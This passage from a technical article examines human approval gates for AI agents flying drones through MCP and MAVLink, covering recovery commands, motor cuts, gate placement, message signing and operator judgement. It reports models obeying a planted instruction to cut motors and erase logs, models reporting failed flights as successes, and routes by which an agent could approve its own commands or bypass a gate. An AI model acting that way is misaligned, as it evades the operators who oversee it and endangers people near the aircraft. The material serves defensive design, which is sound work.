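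Shortening a mission usually makes it safer, but skipping a waypoint may not. If three waypoints take the aircraft around a tree, skipping the middle one sends it straight at the tree. The gate can allow the agent to skip a waypoint if the new leg stays inside the area the operator approved. Ending the survey early and returning along an approved path needs no new decision.

Whether a route change needs separate approval also depends on who proposed it. During one flight in tests by Ludwig and colleagues, the operator told the agents to bring one aircraft home early and give its remaining waypoints to another. This order can count as approval of the transfer because the operator specified it. But the supervising agent could also reassign waypoints by itself when an aircraft reported a low battery. The second aircraft would then fly a longer route that nobody had approved, which would use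 more of its battery and might conflict with other traffic. It should finish its approved route or hold while a person reviews the added waypoints.

Safety software can create a similar mismatch. Deepak61296's tool limits altitude and pulls horizontal targets back inside the geofence. The aircraft stays inside the boundary but may fly to a point the operator didn't approve. When a target breaks a limit, the gate should reject it and present the corrected target as a new request.

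### Recovery commands and when they fail

Hieutachi's tool never requires confirmation for holding position, landing or returning home, on the documented principle that "de-escalation must always be cheap." DroneServer likewise requires no code for an emergency stop that lands the aircraft or brings it home, and never limits how often an agent can request this stop. If a command to stop had to wait 15 seconds for approval, an aircraft flying at 5 meters per second would travel another 75 meters.

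Other developers are stricter. mavctl requires its flag for landing and return, and ADOS MCP lists both among the flight functions that need confirmation. The ClawHub scanner recommends explicit user approval before arming, takeoff, landing or any movement. Requiring approval to land would prevent an agent from landing in a bad place, but it could also keep an aircraft with a failing battery in the air until someone responds.

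Even tools that exempt recovery commands from confirmation can block them in other ways. In hieutachi's read-only mode, the agent can't land the aircraft, hold its position or bring it home. Deepak61296's tool blocks its emergency stop on a real aircraft unless the user has enabled real flights in advance. Glama's *ardupilot-mcp* describes similar switches, one for commands that operate the vehicle and another for real hardware. These switches are reasonable before takeoff, but if someone restarts the software in its restricted mode during a flight, the agent loses its recovery commands and a person has to bring the aircraft down by other means.

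Recovery commands can also cause accidents. Landing at the current position destroys a drone if it is over a pond and may injure people if it is over a crowd. On an automatic return, the drone normally flies straight home at a preset height, which is dangerous if a mast or tall tree is in the way.

Even pausing a mission can be dangerous. Burke withdrew the pause function from an earlier version of DroneServer after it caused a drone to crash from 25 meters, according to that version's documentation, *MAVLink MCP Server*. The crash report's title mentions Loiter mode, in which the pilot's throttle stick controls an ArduPilot copter's climb and descent. A stick left low makes the copter descend, which may explain the crash. Burke directs users to a different function for holding position. A gate should therefore exempt a recovery function from approval only after someone has tested that function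 on that type of vehicle.

Operators can approve recovery behavior in advance by reviewing the return height, the path home and one or two landing places along with the mission. The aircraft could then use them without waiting. If the agent selects a different landing place, a healthy aircraft should hold while the agent requests approval, but a failing one should land at once.

This arrangement still depends on something triggering the recovery. In one of Ludwig and colleagues' flights, wind made an aircraft miss its final waypoint, where the return home was supposed to begin. The return therefore never started, and a person had to take over manually.

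### Cutting the motors in flight

Cutting the motors is the hardest case because it can be both an emergency stop and the cause of a crash. If a drone is heading toward a crowd and ignores every other command, dropping it into an empty field may be the least bad option, but cutting the motors when it is already over the crowd could kill someone. A fixed risk tier cannot reflect this difference, and a person may have only a second or two to judge it.

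The need for speed is a good reason to give an immediate motor cut to a person, but not to an AI agent. DroneServer requires a confirmation code, so an agent needs two model turns to cut the motors. At the median speeds Ramos Silva and Burke measured, that takes between 1.2 and 6.2 seconds, during which an aircraft flying at 5 meters per second travels 6 to 31 meters. They call the agent's emergency stop the weakest in the system. During their real flights, a safety pilot held a radio switch that could cut the motors without using the server or the model.

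The term "emergency stop" can also cover both landing and cutting the motors, which makes an airborne drone fall. DroneServer's emergency stop has modes for landing, returning home and cutting the motors, and at first even cutting the motors required no code. In one trial, the model GPT-5.2 used this mode after a planted instruction told it to cut the motors. The simulated aircraft was on the ground and unarmed, so nothing moved. Ramos Silva and Burke then made the mode require a code. In deepak61296's tool, an emergency stop means returning home, and the agent can't disarm an airborne vehicle.

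Under SINT's rules, a hardware emergency stop skips every check, which works for machines that become safer without power. For a drone, the designer first has to decide whether the stop should make it hold position, land or fall.

There is still an argument for letting the agent cut the motors, because a distant operator may have a slow connection and the agent may be the first to receive a report that a propeller has caught on something. But if the drone is on the ground, ordinary disarming is enough. mavctl permits ordinary disarming only when there is evidence that the vehicle is on the ground, and keeps a forced version for emergencies. The agent may not need to disarm the drone at all. On DroneServer's real aircraft, the motors disarmed automatically 1.3 to 5 seconds before the model's disarm command.

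An agent should have no way to cut the motors in flight, because bad telemetry could make it wrong about both the emergency and what is below the drone. A person at the site should have a guarded switch that cuts them immediately, with no request or second confirmation. If nobody can be there to use the switch, the flight needs an automatic system that can bring the aircraft down safely.

### The field survey from request to landing

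Before the survey, the agent checks the battery and GPS, plans the 16 points and uploads the mission. None of this needs approval while the aircraft is disarmed on the ground, because the operator will review the complete plan before anything moves.

The approval request should identify the aircraft and show the route on a map, with the field boundary, launch point and nearby roads. It should give the survey height as 20 meters above the launch point and list what the aircraft will do at each waypoint. It should also show the route's 640-meter length, the expected duration, the battery reserve, the return path and the landing places. The operator then confirms that the launch area is clear. This approval lasts one minute, and if the aircraft hasn't armed by then, the operator has to check again.

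| Step | Does it wait? | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Read telemetry, plan and upload the mission on the ground | No | Aircraft status and the draft route |
| Arm, take off and start the mission | Yes, for one approval | The complete plan and the launch-area check |
| Fly the approved route and take pictures | No | Live position on the route |
| Hold, return or land as approved | No | An alert with the reason |
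| Fly outside the approved route or limits | Yes | The old and new routes |
| Change the fence or home position | Yes, for a separate approval | The old and new settings |
| Disarm after landing | No | Motor status |
| Force arming or cut the motors in flight | Not available to the agent | The operator's own controls |

Suppose the picture at point 12 is blurred and the agent requests another from 10 meters, which is below the approved height. The aircraft holds at 20 meters while the operator reviews the request. The screen shows the new height, any trees near that point and how much battery would remain. If the operator hasn't answered by the time the battery falls to the reserve set in the plan, the aircraft returns home along the approved path without the second picture.

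## Where can the gate be built in, and how does a request pass through it?

The aircraft holds at point 12 only if a check stops the agent's command to descend before the autopilot acts on it. Developers can put this check in six places between the language model and the motors. Checks closer to the model can use more information about what the operator wanted, but they cover fewer of the programs that can send a command.

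| Place | Information available there | What it can block | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's instructions | The whole conversation | Nothing, if the model ignores them | All other senders |
| Host application | The conversation and each tool call | Any tool call by its own model | Other hosts, scripts, ground stations |
| MCP server | Function, arguments, client, recent telemetry | Any call to its functions | Any program that sends MAVLink itself |
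| Gateway or MAVLink router | Every message sent through it | Any of those messages | A second radio link or a USB cable |
| Companion computer | The same messages, plus onboard sensors | Anything that arrives through it | A radio wired directly to the autopilot |
| Autopilot | Every command and the vehicle's own state estimate | Mainly arming, with today's software | Forced commands, changed settings |

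### From the agent's instructions to the vehicle

An instruction to the model such as "ask the operator before takeoff" takes almost no work to add and may prevent many mistakes. But the model still decides whether to ask, even when it has misread a request or followed a planted one. Before cutting the motors, DroneServer sends the model a message asking it not to confirm a request that came from text it was reading, but some models confirmed anyway.

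The host application is the first place where ordinary code can stop a command. It can show the operator each tool call beside the original request, so it is the best place to notice that a waypoint is over the wrong field. However, its approval prompts cover only its own model, and a second chat program connected to the same MCP server may have none. Prompts are also less useful in code mode, where the model writes a short program that calls many functions. An operator who approves that program can't always tell which commands it will send, because they may depend on what the program reads while running.

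A check in the MCP server covers every host that uses the server, but not a ground station or script that sends MAVLink directly. Ramos Silva and Burke list this gap among the limits of DroneServer's geofence. A similar bypass is possible with davidbitton's tool, which runs inside MAVProxy, a command-line ground station, and shares its connection to the vehicle. Switching off the tool's flight functions stops the agent from calling them, but anyone at the MAVProxy console can still arm the aircraft. By default the tool accepts connections only from the same computer, which keeps out programs on other computers but not an agent with a terminal on that one.

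A MAVLink router passes messages between several programs and the vehicle, so a check there covers the agent and every ground station connected through it. The router works with MAVLink messages instead of function names, and it has to track each item of the earlier mission upload to determine what a mission start would do.

A relay can strip an operator's signed approval from a command before the aircraft can verify it. *Post-quantum authentication for MAVLink C2*, a post on ArduPilot's forum, describes a test in which the developer added a 4,627-byte signature to the end of a command and sent it through MAVProxy. The message reached MAVProxy with 4,668 bytes and left with 41, because MAVProxy had rebuilt the command from its contents and dropped the signature without a warning. Proof of approval should therefore travel in its own message, or the gate should check it before the command reaches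 any relay that rebuilds commands this way.

A companion computer is a small computer carried on the vehicle beside the autopilot. On Ramos Silva and Burke's aircraft, it only relayed MAVLink over WiFi. A gate on this computer could keep checking commands after the ground network fails, but no new approval could reach it, so it would have to hold every command except recovery commands.

No single place has both the operator's request and control over every sender, so it makes sense for the host or MCP server to prepare the approval request and for a check closer to the vehicle to enforce the answer.

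### A takeoff request in SINT

SINT uses a gateway. Adapters called bridges convert MCP calls, MAVLink commands and other formats into a standard request that identifies the agent, the resource and the action, along with physical details such as speed. Suppose the survey agent requests takeoff. The SINT Protocol README gives this order:

1. **Schema.** The gateway rejects the request if a field is missing or malformed.
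2. **Token.** It checks that the agent's signed permission is genuine and that nobody has revoked it or let it expire.
3. **Scope.** The permission must cover this drone and this action.
4. **Rate.** The gateway counts the agent's recent requests.
5. **Physical limits.** It compares the request with the limits on speed, force and area in the permission.
6. **Forbidden sequences.** It looks for prohibited combinations of actions, even if each action is allowed separately.
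7. **Tier.** It assigns a risk tier, which for takeoff starts at T2.
8. **Approval queue.** The takeoff waits for a reviewer. A refusal or a timeout ends the request.
9. **Release.** The approved command continues to the drone.

A tenth step charges for the action if the owner has set up billing.

The signed permission in step 2 is a capability token, which the agent must present with every request. A token for the survey might let the agent move one drone at up to 5 meters per second, inside the north field, until five o'clock. If the agent changed the speed limit, the digital signature would no longer match. The agent can give another agent a narrower token, in a chain of up to three steps, but no token can permit more than the one it came from. An administrator can revoke a token immediately. A token is a standing permission, so the takeoff still needs separate approval.

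The gateway records its decisions in a log. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, which is a short fingerprint calculated from that entry's contents. If someone edits an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the later fingerprints, so the operator should keep the latest one on another machine. According to a later copy of the SINT Protocol documentation, the software can also issue two linked receipts, one before an action and one after it. This suits drones well because a drone can accept a command without completing it.

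The gateway checks physical limits before the request enters the queue, and the published sequence has no second check after approval. If the reviewer takes four minutes, the wind, the battery charge or who is near the aircraft may have changed by the time the command is sent.

SINT's developers guarantee that no agent action bypasses the gateway. This holds only if the agent has no other route to the drone, since a MAVLink packet from another program does not pass through SINT. SINT also lets requests continue if the billing or rate-limit system fails. This is sensible for billing, but an agent stuck in a loop could flood the reviewer with requests while the rate counter is down. In production mode, the later version will not start without durable storage and authentication.

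### A request in DroneServer

DroneServer has a similar sequence of checks inside the MCP server but no human approval step. Ramos Silva and Burke list the checks in this order: client, vehicle state, danger tier, rate limit, confirmation code, bounds, geofence and preconditions.

The first check stops clients that only have permission to read telemetry from sending commands. If a destructive command arrives without a one-time code, the server returns one instead of continuing. The remaining checks cover altitude, speed and coordinates, then the geofence, then the command's preconditions. These limits apply even when the code is valid, so the server rejects a climb to 5,000 meters even if it has been confirmed.

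The code is valid for a short time and only for the same client, command and arguments. When the model repeats the request with the code, the call goes through all the checks again. A person's approval should have the same limits as the code. A gate that replaced the code with an operator's decision could also repeat the checks after approval, so that the vehicle would always be checked again after a long wait.

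When DroneServer rejects a call, it identifies the rule and suggests a remedy. In 27 routine simulated flights, the server rejected at least one command because of a limit, an unmet precondition or a missing confirmation, and 22 of those flights still succeeded. But after a person refuses a takeoff, the message should tell the agent to abandon it, because a suggested remedy could lead the agent to find another command that lifts the aircraft.

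If the checks themselves produce an internal error, DroneServer blocks the call.

### How much delay do the checks add?

DroneServer's checks added a median of 0.12 milliseconds to a call. The SINT Protocol preprint reports that 99% of requests took 5.1 milliseconds or less over 600 runs on an Apple M3 Pro laptop. The developers' README gives about 3 milliseconds. They kept the data in memory for the preprint's test, so a system that writes every log entry to a database would probably be slower.

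The checks take 5.1 milliseconds, during which an aircraft flying at 5 meters per second travels 2.6 centimeters. An operator who needs 15 seconds to answer takes about 3,000 times as long, so leaving out a check saves almost no time. But the corrections that an autopilot makes hundreds of times a second should never pass through an approval gate.

### What can the autopilots enforce?

A check in the autopilot applies no matter which program sends the command. ArduPilot and PX4 have several such checks, but they mostly control arming, so an aircraft already in flight can receive a new destination without passing them.

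The checks before arming are useful for preparing an approval request, although they can't determine whether the operator wants the flight. PX4 runs them ten times a second and sends the list of failures to ground stations. ArduPilot can also require the stored mission to include items such as takeoff, landing or return to launch. If the gate reads these results before requesting approval, the operator doesn't have to review a flight that can't start.

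Many vehicles have a **safety switch**, a physical button, often on the GPS unit, that someone must press before the vehicle can arm. ArduPilot lets users disable the switch by changing one parameter. On PX4, the switch has no effect by default, but PX4 can be set to accept only the button, only a MAVLink command, or either one.

Only the third setting shows that someone touched the vehicle. Even with that setting, PX4 doesn't require another press after the vehicle disarms, so the agent could arm it again while the operator is changing the battery. Setting COM_FORCE_SAFETY to 1 makes PX4 require a new press each time. Together, these two settings require a simple approval for each arming, as long as the agent can't change parameters and restart the autopilot. They suit the survey, where the operator stands near the launch point, but not a drone that takes off from an unattended dock.

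**PX4's external authorization.** PX4 supports the arm authorization described earlier, in which an outside program decides whether the vehicle may arm. When an arming request arrives, the autopilot sends command 3001 (MAV_CMD_ARM_AUTHORIZATION_REQUEST) to the authorizer. Under MAVLink's rules, the authorizer can accept the request, reject it temporarily or deny it. A denial can include a reason and the number of the waypoint that caused it.

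In a post on PX4's forum, a developer using MAVLink arm authorization set the parameter COM_ARM_AUTH to 1,280,001. That number encodes both a timeout of 5,000 milliseconds and an authorizer with system number 1 (5,000 × 256 + 1). Later versions of PX4 split the value into separate parameters whose names begin with COM_ARM_AUTH.

An operator who needs 15 seconds would miss a five-second timeout, so it is better for the operator to approve the flight before the agent tries to arm. The authorizer can then answer at once from the stored decision. The same developer found a bug that shows why that decision must apply only once. The first arming attempt failed, but the authorizer's replies stayed in a queue. The developer then shut down the authorizer, and the second attempt succeeded using the old replies. PX4's developers have since fixed the bug.

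Programs on a companion computer have another way to report problems. PX4's *ArmingCheckRequest* describes a regular request for registered components, such as external navigation modes, to report any reason the vehicle should not arm.

**ArduPilot's scripts.** In *Arming using companion computer parameter*, a thread on ArduPilot's forum, a user wanted to prevent the ground station QGroundControl from arming a boat without permission from the boat's companion computer. Replies explain that ArduPilot doesn't support MAVLink's authorization messages. It offers the same control to Lua scripts that run on the autopilot. Once a script has registered as an authorizer, the vehicle can't arm without the script's explicit permission. ArduPilot allows up to three authorizers.

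ArduPilot's *Lua Scripts* warns that scripts have low priority and may not run on schedule. A slow script only delays permission to arm, which is harmless, and a script that crashes before arming blocks arming. But a script that never loads, perhaps because someone removed the memory card, can't register as an authorizer, so it can't block arming. ArduPilot therefore has optional checks that compare the loaded and running scripts with stored checksums.

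The script should read approval from an input the agent can't control. If it reads one of the parameters reserved for scripts, an agent that can write parameters could approve its own request. A switch on the pilot's radio transmitter is a better input, provided the gate blocks MAVLink messages that override the radio's channels. The gate should also block file transfers, which could replace the script, and forced arming, which is meant to override arming checks, including script authorization.

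ArduPilot can be set to accept control messages from only one ground station, identified by its system number. This prevents accidents when two ground stations are connected, but the agent's software can use that number too. MAVLink's newer messages for requesting control might manage several operators better. In *development.xml*, ArduPilot contributor peterbarker proposed adding one of these messages for discussion, but doubted that they were fit for purpose.

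### Message signing and who holds the key

PX4's arm authorization has the same weakness as ArduPilot's restriction. The autopilot recognizes the authorizer by its system number, so an agent that can send raw MAVLink may be able to answer in the authorizer's place. Message signing can prevent this only if the agent has no access to the key.

MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* defines a 13-byte addition to each packet: one byte for the link, six for the time and six for the signature. The sender calculates the signature from a secret 32-byte key and the packet:

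signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + header + payload + checksum + link + time)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and the plus signs mean the sender joins the parts end to end. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and rejects the packet if the result differs. It also rejects a packet whose timestamp is earlier than that of the last packet from the same source on that link. This stops someone from recording an arming command and sending it again.

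The owner can make a gate hard to bypass by sharing the key with the gate and the operator's ground station but not with the agent. The autopilot then rejects commands that the agent sends directly. The key and the gate should be on a computer, or at least in a user account, that the agent can't read or control.

Without a key, nothing forces commands to pass through the gate. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* confirms that messages are unauthenticated by default, which it calls intentional for development. ICS-CERT's security record *PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* (2026) reports that an unauthenticated sender can even open an interactive shell on the autopilot with one type of message. A gate that checked only flight commands would miss that message.

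The two autopilots apply signing differently:

| | PX4 | ArduPilot |
|---|---|---|
| USB connection | Requires signatures | Exempt |
| MAVLink version 1 | Unsigned, so rejected | Not protected |
| Exceptions | Heartbeats and radio status; traffic warnings on links set up for them | Telemetry still reaches ground stations without the key |

If the companion computer connects to the autopilot by USB, the USB exemption in ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing* would let an agent running on that computer send commands without a key.

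PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* describes a scheme in which all devices share one key, so a signature can't show whether a message came from the operator's ground station or from a camera that also has the key. PX4 also accepts the first key in an unsigned message on any link, although it rejects key changes while the vehicle is armed. If the owner never sets a key, an agent that can send raw MAVLink could install its own while the vehicle is disarmed and lock out the operator's ground station. Recovery would then require physical access.

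### A gate in pseudocode

The outline below combines these parts. For the survey, `command` is a single request to fly the stored plan. After approval, the gate sends the arming, takeoff and mission start commands itself and repeats the last state check before each one.

```
on request(command):
    if is_recovery(command):              # tested hold, land or return
        send(command)
        try_to_record(command, "recovery")
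        return

    try:
        state = read_state(command.vehicle)
        check_limits(command, state)
        approval = none

        if needs_approval(command, state):
            terms = fingerprint(command)  # vehicle, command, parameters,

# plan, fence and home position
            approval = ask_operator(command, terms)
            require approval.answer == "yes"
            require approval.terms == fingerprint(command)
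            require time_now() < approval.expiry
            require mark_as_used(approval)    # succeeds only once

        check_limits(command, read_state(command.vehicle))
        record(command, approval)
        send(command)

    on refusal or any error:
        refuse(command)
        try_to_record(command, "refused")
```

The function `ask_operator` uses a separate approval channel and treats no reply as a refusal. The gate calculates the fingerprint before and after the operator's decision because the command alone doesn't identify the flight. A mission start command contains the numbers of the first and last items but not the route, so the agent could replace all 16 waypoints while the operator is reading without changing the command.

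| Step left out | What can go wrong on the survey |
|---|---|
| Bind to the vehicle | The agent uses approval for one drone to arm another while someone is fitting its battery |
| Bind to the command and parameters | Approval to take off to 20 meters also works for 100 meters |
| Bind to the plan, fence and home position | The aircraft flies a route that the agent uploaded after the review |
| Expiry | The agent uses a morning approval in the afternoon, when people are in the field |
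| One use | After landing, the agent arms the aircraft again without asking |
| Recheck the state | The operator approves "10 meters north" at one point, but wind has moved the aircraft and a tree is now in the way |
| Refuse on error | The map fails to load, the gate skips the area check and the aircraft takes off |
| Record the decision | After a crash, nobody can establish which route the operator approved |

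Recovery commands come before the error handling because a full disk or an unavailable map should not stop an aircraft from landing. If the gate program crashes, the agent can't send even those commands. The operator therefore needs a direct link to the vehicle, and the autopilot needs working failsafes.

If no acknowledgement of a command arrives, the gate itself should resend the identical message for a short time, because a second request from the agent would need a new approval. If there is still no answer, the gate should read the vehicle's state before anyone tries again, since the vehicle may have carried out the command and only the reply was lost.

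Another program could upload a new mission in the short time between the last comparison and the moment the command leaves. The gate can block uploads that pass through it until the vehicle has acknowledged the start. Blocking uploads from senders that bypass the gate requires message signing, with as few devices as possible holding the key.

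## Can an agent end up approving its own command?

The gate described above works only if the answer to `ask_operator` comes from a person. If the agent can supply the answer, the checks on expiry, single use and the plan's fingerprint all pass, and the log records an approval that no person gave.

### A one-time code sent to the model

DroneServer's confirmation step has this flaw because the server sends its one-time code to the model instead of a person. Ramos Silva and Burke measured the effect in their prompt-injection mission, which eleven models flew in simulation, five times on each autopilot. xAI's Grok 4.20 counted as two of the eleven because it flew with and without reasoning, the text a model generates to work through a problem before it acts.

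The server rejected every code that a model invented. But Grok 4.20 with reasoning off returned the genuine code and cut the motors in all ten of its trials. In six of them, it also returned a code to erase the flight logs. With reasoning on, it refused every time.

Reasoning isn't a dependable safeguard, however. Qwen3-235B-thinking, a reasoning model with 235 billion parameters, also returned the code and cut the motors. So did gemma-4-e4b, a 4-billion-parameter model running on a laptop. Neither was in the main group, where nine of the eleven models ran no destructive command. In a single trial on a real aircraft, the model refused and the aircraft never armed.

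In Grok's ten trials, the simulated aircraft was on the ground and disarmed, so cutting the motors had no physical effect. The model might have behaved differently if the aircraft had been flying at 20 meters. The confirmation step alone would not have stopped the model from cutting the motors, because the server accepts a genuine code from whichever model received it.

The code does prevent some errors. A model that calls the wrong function by accident has to repeat the mistake before anything happens. A forged code fails because the model can only guess it, and a replayed one fails because each code works only once. But a correct code shows only that the sender received the server's last reply, and the agent always receives it. If the model writes a program to call the tools, that program could return the code without the model reading the warning. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend a second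 step that the model can neither read nor write, such as a button for the operator, but they have not built one.

### Flags and approve functions

Hieutachi's mavlink-mcp relies on the agent even more. The agent sets the confirmation flag itself, and the only safeguard is an instruction in the tool descriptions on Glama to "never set confirm=true on your own initiative." The operator answers in the chat, which the server can't access, so the server receives the same takeoff request whether the operator approved it or the agent confirmed it by itself. The project's Python example sets the flag in a script without asking anyone.

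The documentation concludes that an agent "cannot legitimately take off in a single autonomous step." This is a rule for the agent to follow, and the server cannot enforce it. The flag is also a weaker safeguard than DroneServer's code, because the agent can set it on the first call without receiving a warning. A model that returned the code would probably set the flag too. mavctl's flag has the same weakness when an agent runs the program.

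SINT has an approval queue, but its MCP server offers agents the tool that releases requests from the queue, `sint__approve`. According to Glama's *sint__approve*, the tool's two inputs are the request's ID and an optional name for the approver, which defaults to the current agent. Another tool lists the IDs of all waiting requests.

When the software holds a call for approval, "the agent receives a sint__approve instruction," according to the project's README, reproduced in Pkg Stats' *sint-mcp*. The README lists the built-in tools as operator-facing and exempt from the policy that governs other tools. It describes no check that prevents an agent from approving its own request. The code may contain one, but the documentation gives adopters no reason to rely on it.

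Another version of the tool's description, quoted in PolicyLayer's *sint__approve*, permits its use only "after human or operator review," which is again an instruction to the model. PolicyLayer, which sells access controls for MCP tools, recommends a limit of ten `sint__approve` calls a minute, but an agent needs only one to approve its own takeoff. PolicyLayer's software can also block the tool completely, which is the better setting for the agent's connection.

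The operator can answer approval requests without using the agent's tools. SINT has a separate web address for resolving them, and the later SINT Protocol README describes an operator interface with approve and deny buttons and a countdown. By default, the MCP server waits two minutes for an answer and then denies the request. SINT's queue can work as a real approval gate if only the operator's interface can approve requests and the agent has no access to that interface or its password.

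### What MCP requires

The current MCP specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but does not require it (the wording is "SHOULD", not "MUST"). It also leaves the design of user interaction to developers. A host application can therefore comply with MCP and still let an agent arm a drone without human approval.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server ask the user a question, a feature called elicitation, but only if the host has declared support for it. Since the July 2026 revision, the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the server ends its reply with a request for input instead of holding a connection open while the operator thinks. The host collects the answer and repeats the call with it. A drone server should then check that the repeated call still has the altitude and route the operator saw.

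In form mode, one of elicitation's two modes, the host displays the server's question and returns the answer. This is much better than a flag, because the question can reach the operator without passing through the model. But the server still has to trust the host. In the Model Context Protocol library for Python, a function in the host supplies the answer, and a developer could write one that accepts every request. If the developer doesn't provide a function to answer requests, the elicitation call fails, which is the right default for takeoff.

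In URL mode, the server sends the user to a web page, and the answer never passes through the host, according to Vercel. MCP's developers intended this mode for passwords and other sensitive data. A drone server could use it for approvals by sending the operator to a page that requires a login and shows the flight plan. If the host supports neither mode, the server should refuse to arm the drone until the operator has approved the flight some other way.

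### Keeping the agent out of the approval channel

Base's *Approval Mode* describes a similar arrangement for cryptocurrency payments. When an agent requests a payment, it receives a link and a request ID. The user opens the link and approves the payment in a separate account app, and the agent uses the ID to check whether the payment went through. A drone operator could approve a takeoff the same way.

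Since the agent has the link too, the approval must require something the agent lacks. A small trading tool, backtrader-mcp, accepts approvals only through a command in the local terminal. Its documentation warns that an agent with terminal access could run the command itself, and recommends putting approval under another operating-system account or in a program beyond the agent's reach. Other approval methods have similar gaps:

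| How the operator answers | How an agent might answer instead | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Types "yes" in the chat | Sets the flag without waiting | A check outside the chat |
| Clicks a prompt in the host | Edits the host's settings to allow the tool automatically | No access to those settings |
| Runs a terminal command | Runs the same command | A separate account or computer |
| Uses a web page | Opens it in a browser where the operator is logged in | A new login for each approval |
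| Uses a phone app | Controls the phone from the laptop | No link between the two, and a key that stays on the phone |
| Presses a button wired to the gate | Has no way to press it | Already prevented |

The button is the hardest to forge, but a press doesn't show which command the operator meant to approve. The button needs a screen beside it that displays the request, and the gate should accept a press only for that request.

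DroneServer's code would be more useful if the server sent it to the operator's phone. The operator could type it into the chat for the agent to pass on, because the code would work only for that one command. The text message would also need to describe the command. Otherwise, a manipulated agent could ask for the code "to check the battery" and use it to cut the motors. Answering the gate directly from the phone avoids this risk.

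### Who approved, and what did they see?

SINT's approver field is ordinary text, so a name in it doesn't prove who approved a command. A digital signature is stronger evidence if only the approver's device has the key. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual proposal, not an internet standard, specifies a signature that covers one exact action. The device creates it only after verifying the user, for example with a fingerprint. An earlier draft also forbids whoever initiates an action from approving it. For the survey, the gate would register the operator's phone in advance and reject approvals signed with any other key, including the agent's.

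A signature shows who approved a request, but the operator can still approve the wrong flight if the agent writes the description. Ramos Silva and Burke found that models reported 62 failed flights as successes, and in 34 of those cases the server had sent nothing to support the claim. One model declared its mission complete in the same message that gave the aircraft's position as 1,209 meters from the launch point.

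The gate should therefore build the approval screen itself. It can read the takeoff height and its frame of reference from the command, download the route from the vehicle, and take the position and battery level from telemetry, showing the age of each reading. The agent's reason for the flight can appear in a separate box labeled as the agent's. If the gate can't decode part of a command, it should refuse the request instead of filling the gap with the agent's summary.

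### A system with login and plan review

*SAUCF* (Shah, Aggarwal and Saraswat, 2025) combines several of these measures in a drone system for farms. The operator logs in by voice and face, then describes the job aloud. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, converts the transcribed request into flight settings. Ordinary planning software calculates the waypoints and draws them on a satellite map, where the operator can change or reject the plan. The operator must also manually confirm before the drone arms and takes off, and can take over with a radio controller at any time.

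Shah and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on a DJI Matrice 300, which they controlled through DJI's own software interface instead of MAVLink:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Enrolled users admitted | 8 of 10 |
| Other people admitted | 0 of 10 |
| Average time to log in | 32.2 seconds |
| Average time to produce a plan | 72.8 seconds |
| Commands correctly classed as safe or unsafe | 39 of 40 |
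| Average distance from planned waypoints, at the worst altitude | 0.52 meters |

The login rejected all ten outsiders, but ten people are too few to establish that it is secure. A system that wrongly admits a quarter of outsiders would reject ten in a row about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). Shah and colleagues also report no attempts to fool it with recordings or photographs. The two failures among enrolled users are a practical problem. Background speech or a second person in view of the camera could cause a false rejection, so commands to land or return home should never depend on this login.

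The model's only error in classifying commands was labeling an unsafe command safe. The operator has a chance to catch such an error when reviewing the plan, and the map is a good basis for that review because the planning software draws it from the calculated waypoints. The safeguard for fields larger than 4 hectares is weaker because it relies on GPT-4 to warn the operator, prompt for confirmation and report the answer correctly.

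The login also happens too early to prove who approved the takeoff. Planning alone takes more than a minute after login, and review takes longer. Shah and colleagues describe no second identity check at takeoff, so someone else at the controls could confirm the flight. Repeating the face check then would add about 15 seconds while the aircraft is still on the ground. Shah and colleagues report results for the login, the planner and the flight, but not how often operators noticed a faulty plan.

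### When should two people approve?

Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend that irreversible or destructive actions by AI agents require either two approvers or a "break-glass" procedure, an emergency override that one person can use. According to the SINT Protocol README, the web address that resolves requests can count approvers' votes toward the quorum in SINT's top tier.

If each approver misses a dangerous request 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. The real rate would be higher, because both people may see the same misleading screen or assume that the other has checked the request. The second approver should therefore open the request on another device and answer before seeing the first approver's decision.

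Requiring two approvals is useless if one agent can enter both, so each approver needs a separate key. At least one approver should be someone who didn't ask for the action. If the survey operator tells the agent to switch off the geofence, the operator's approval adds little because it repeats the original request. A colleague might ask why the geofence needs to be off.

Waiting for two people also takes longer. If each has a 90% chance of answering in time, the chance that both do is 81%. The delay is acceptable for removing a geofence or changing a failsafe before takeoff, because the aircraft can stay on the ground until both have answered. In flight, the aircraft should keep its existing limits while it waits.

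## Can people judge these requests well and in time?

Even if only a person can answer approval requests, that person may approve a dangerous one. Researchers have studied how people judge machine proposals, first with pilots and drone operators and more recently with users of AI agents. None of the experiments below had people approve a language model's commands to a real aircraft, so the evidence is indirect.

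### Acting with consent or acting unless vetoed

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT described ten levels of automation, each dividing decisions differently between a person and a computer. At level 5, which researchers call management by consent, the computer carries out its proposal only if a person approves. At level 6, called management by exception, it acts after a set time unless the person vetoes the action. If an operator doesn't respond to a proposed takeoff, the drone stays on the ground at level 5 but takes off at level 6 when the time runs out.

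Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested a veto system. Twelve people each supervised four simulated military drones that had to strike targets on a changing schedule. The software had four versions, each used by three people. The first showed the schedule as a table and the second as a timeline. The third also recommended schedule changes, and the fourth armed and fired weapons automatically unless the operator intervened within 30 seconds. Everyone had an easy session with 7 unexpected events and a hard one with 13.

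In the hard session, the group that received recommendations scored worst because they spent too much effort improving the schedule. Across all groups, people destroyed seven wrong targets in the hard session and one in the easy session. The veto group made more of these errors than the timeline and recommendation groups. Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without looking for evidence against it. But the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the plain-table group, which had no automatic firing to rely on, also made more of these errors than those two groups.

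Studies of consent disagree too. Cummings and Mitchell report that Ruff and colleagues found consent better than both manual control and a veto system in one experiment, but found no difference in a later one. Cummings and Mitchell's own recommendation software did badly, but it only suggested changes, so their experiment didn't truly test consent.

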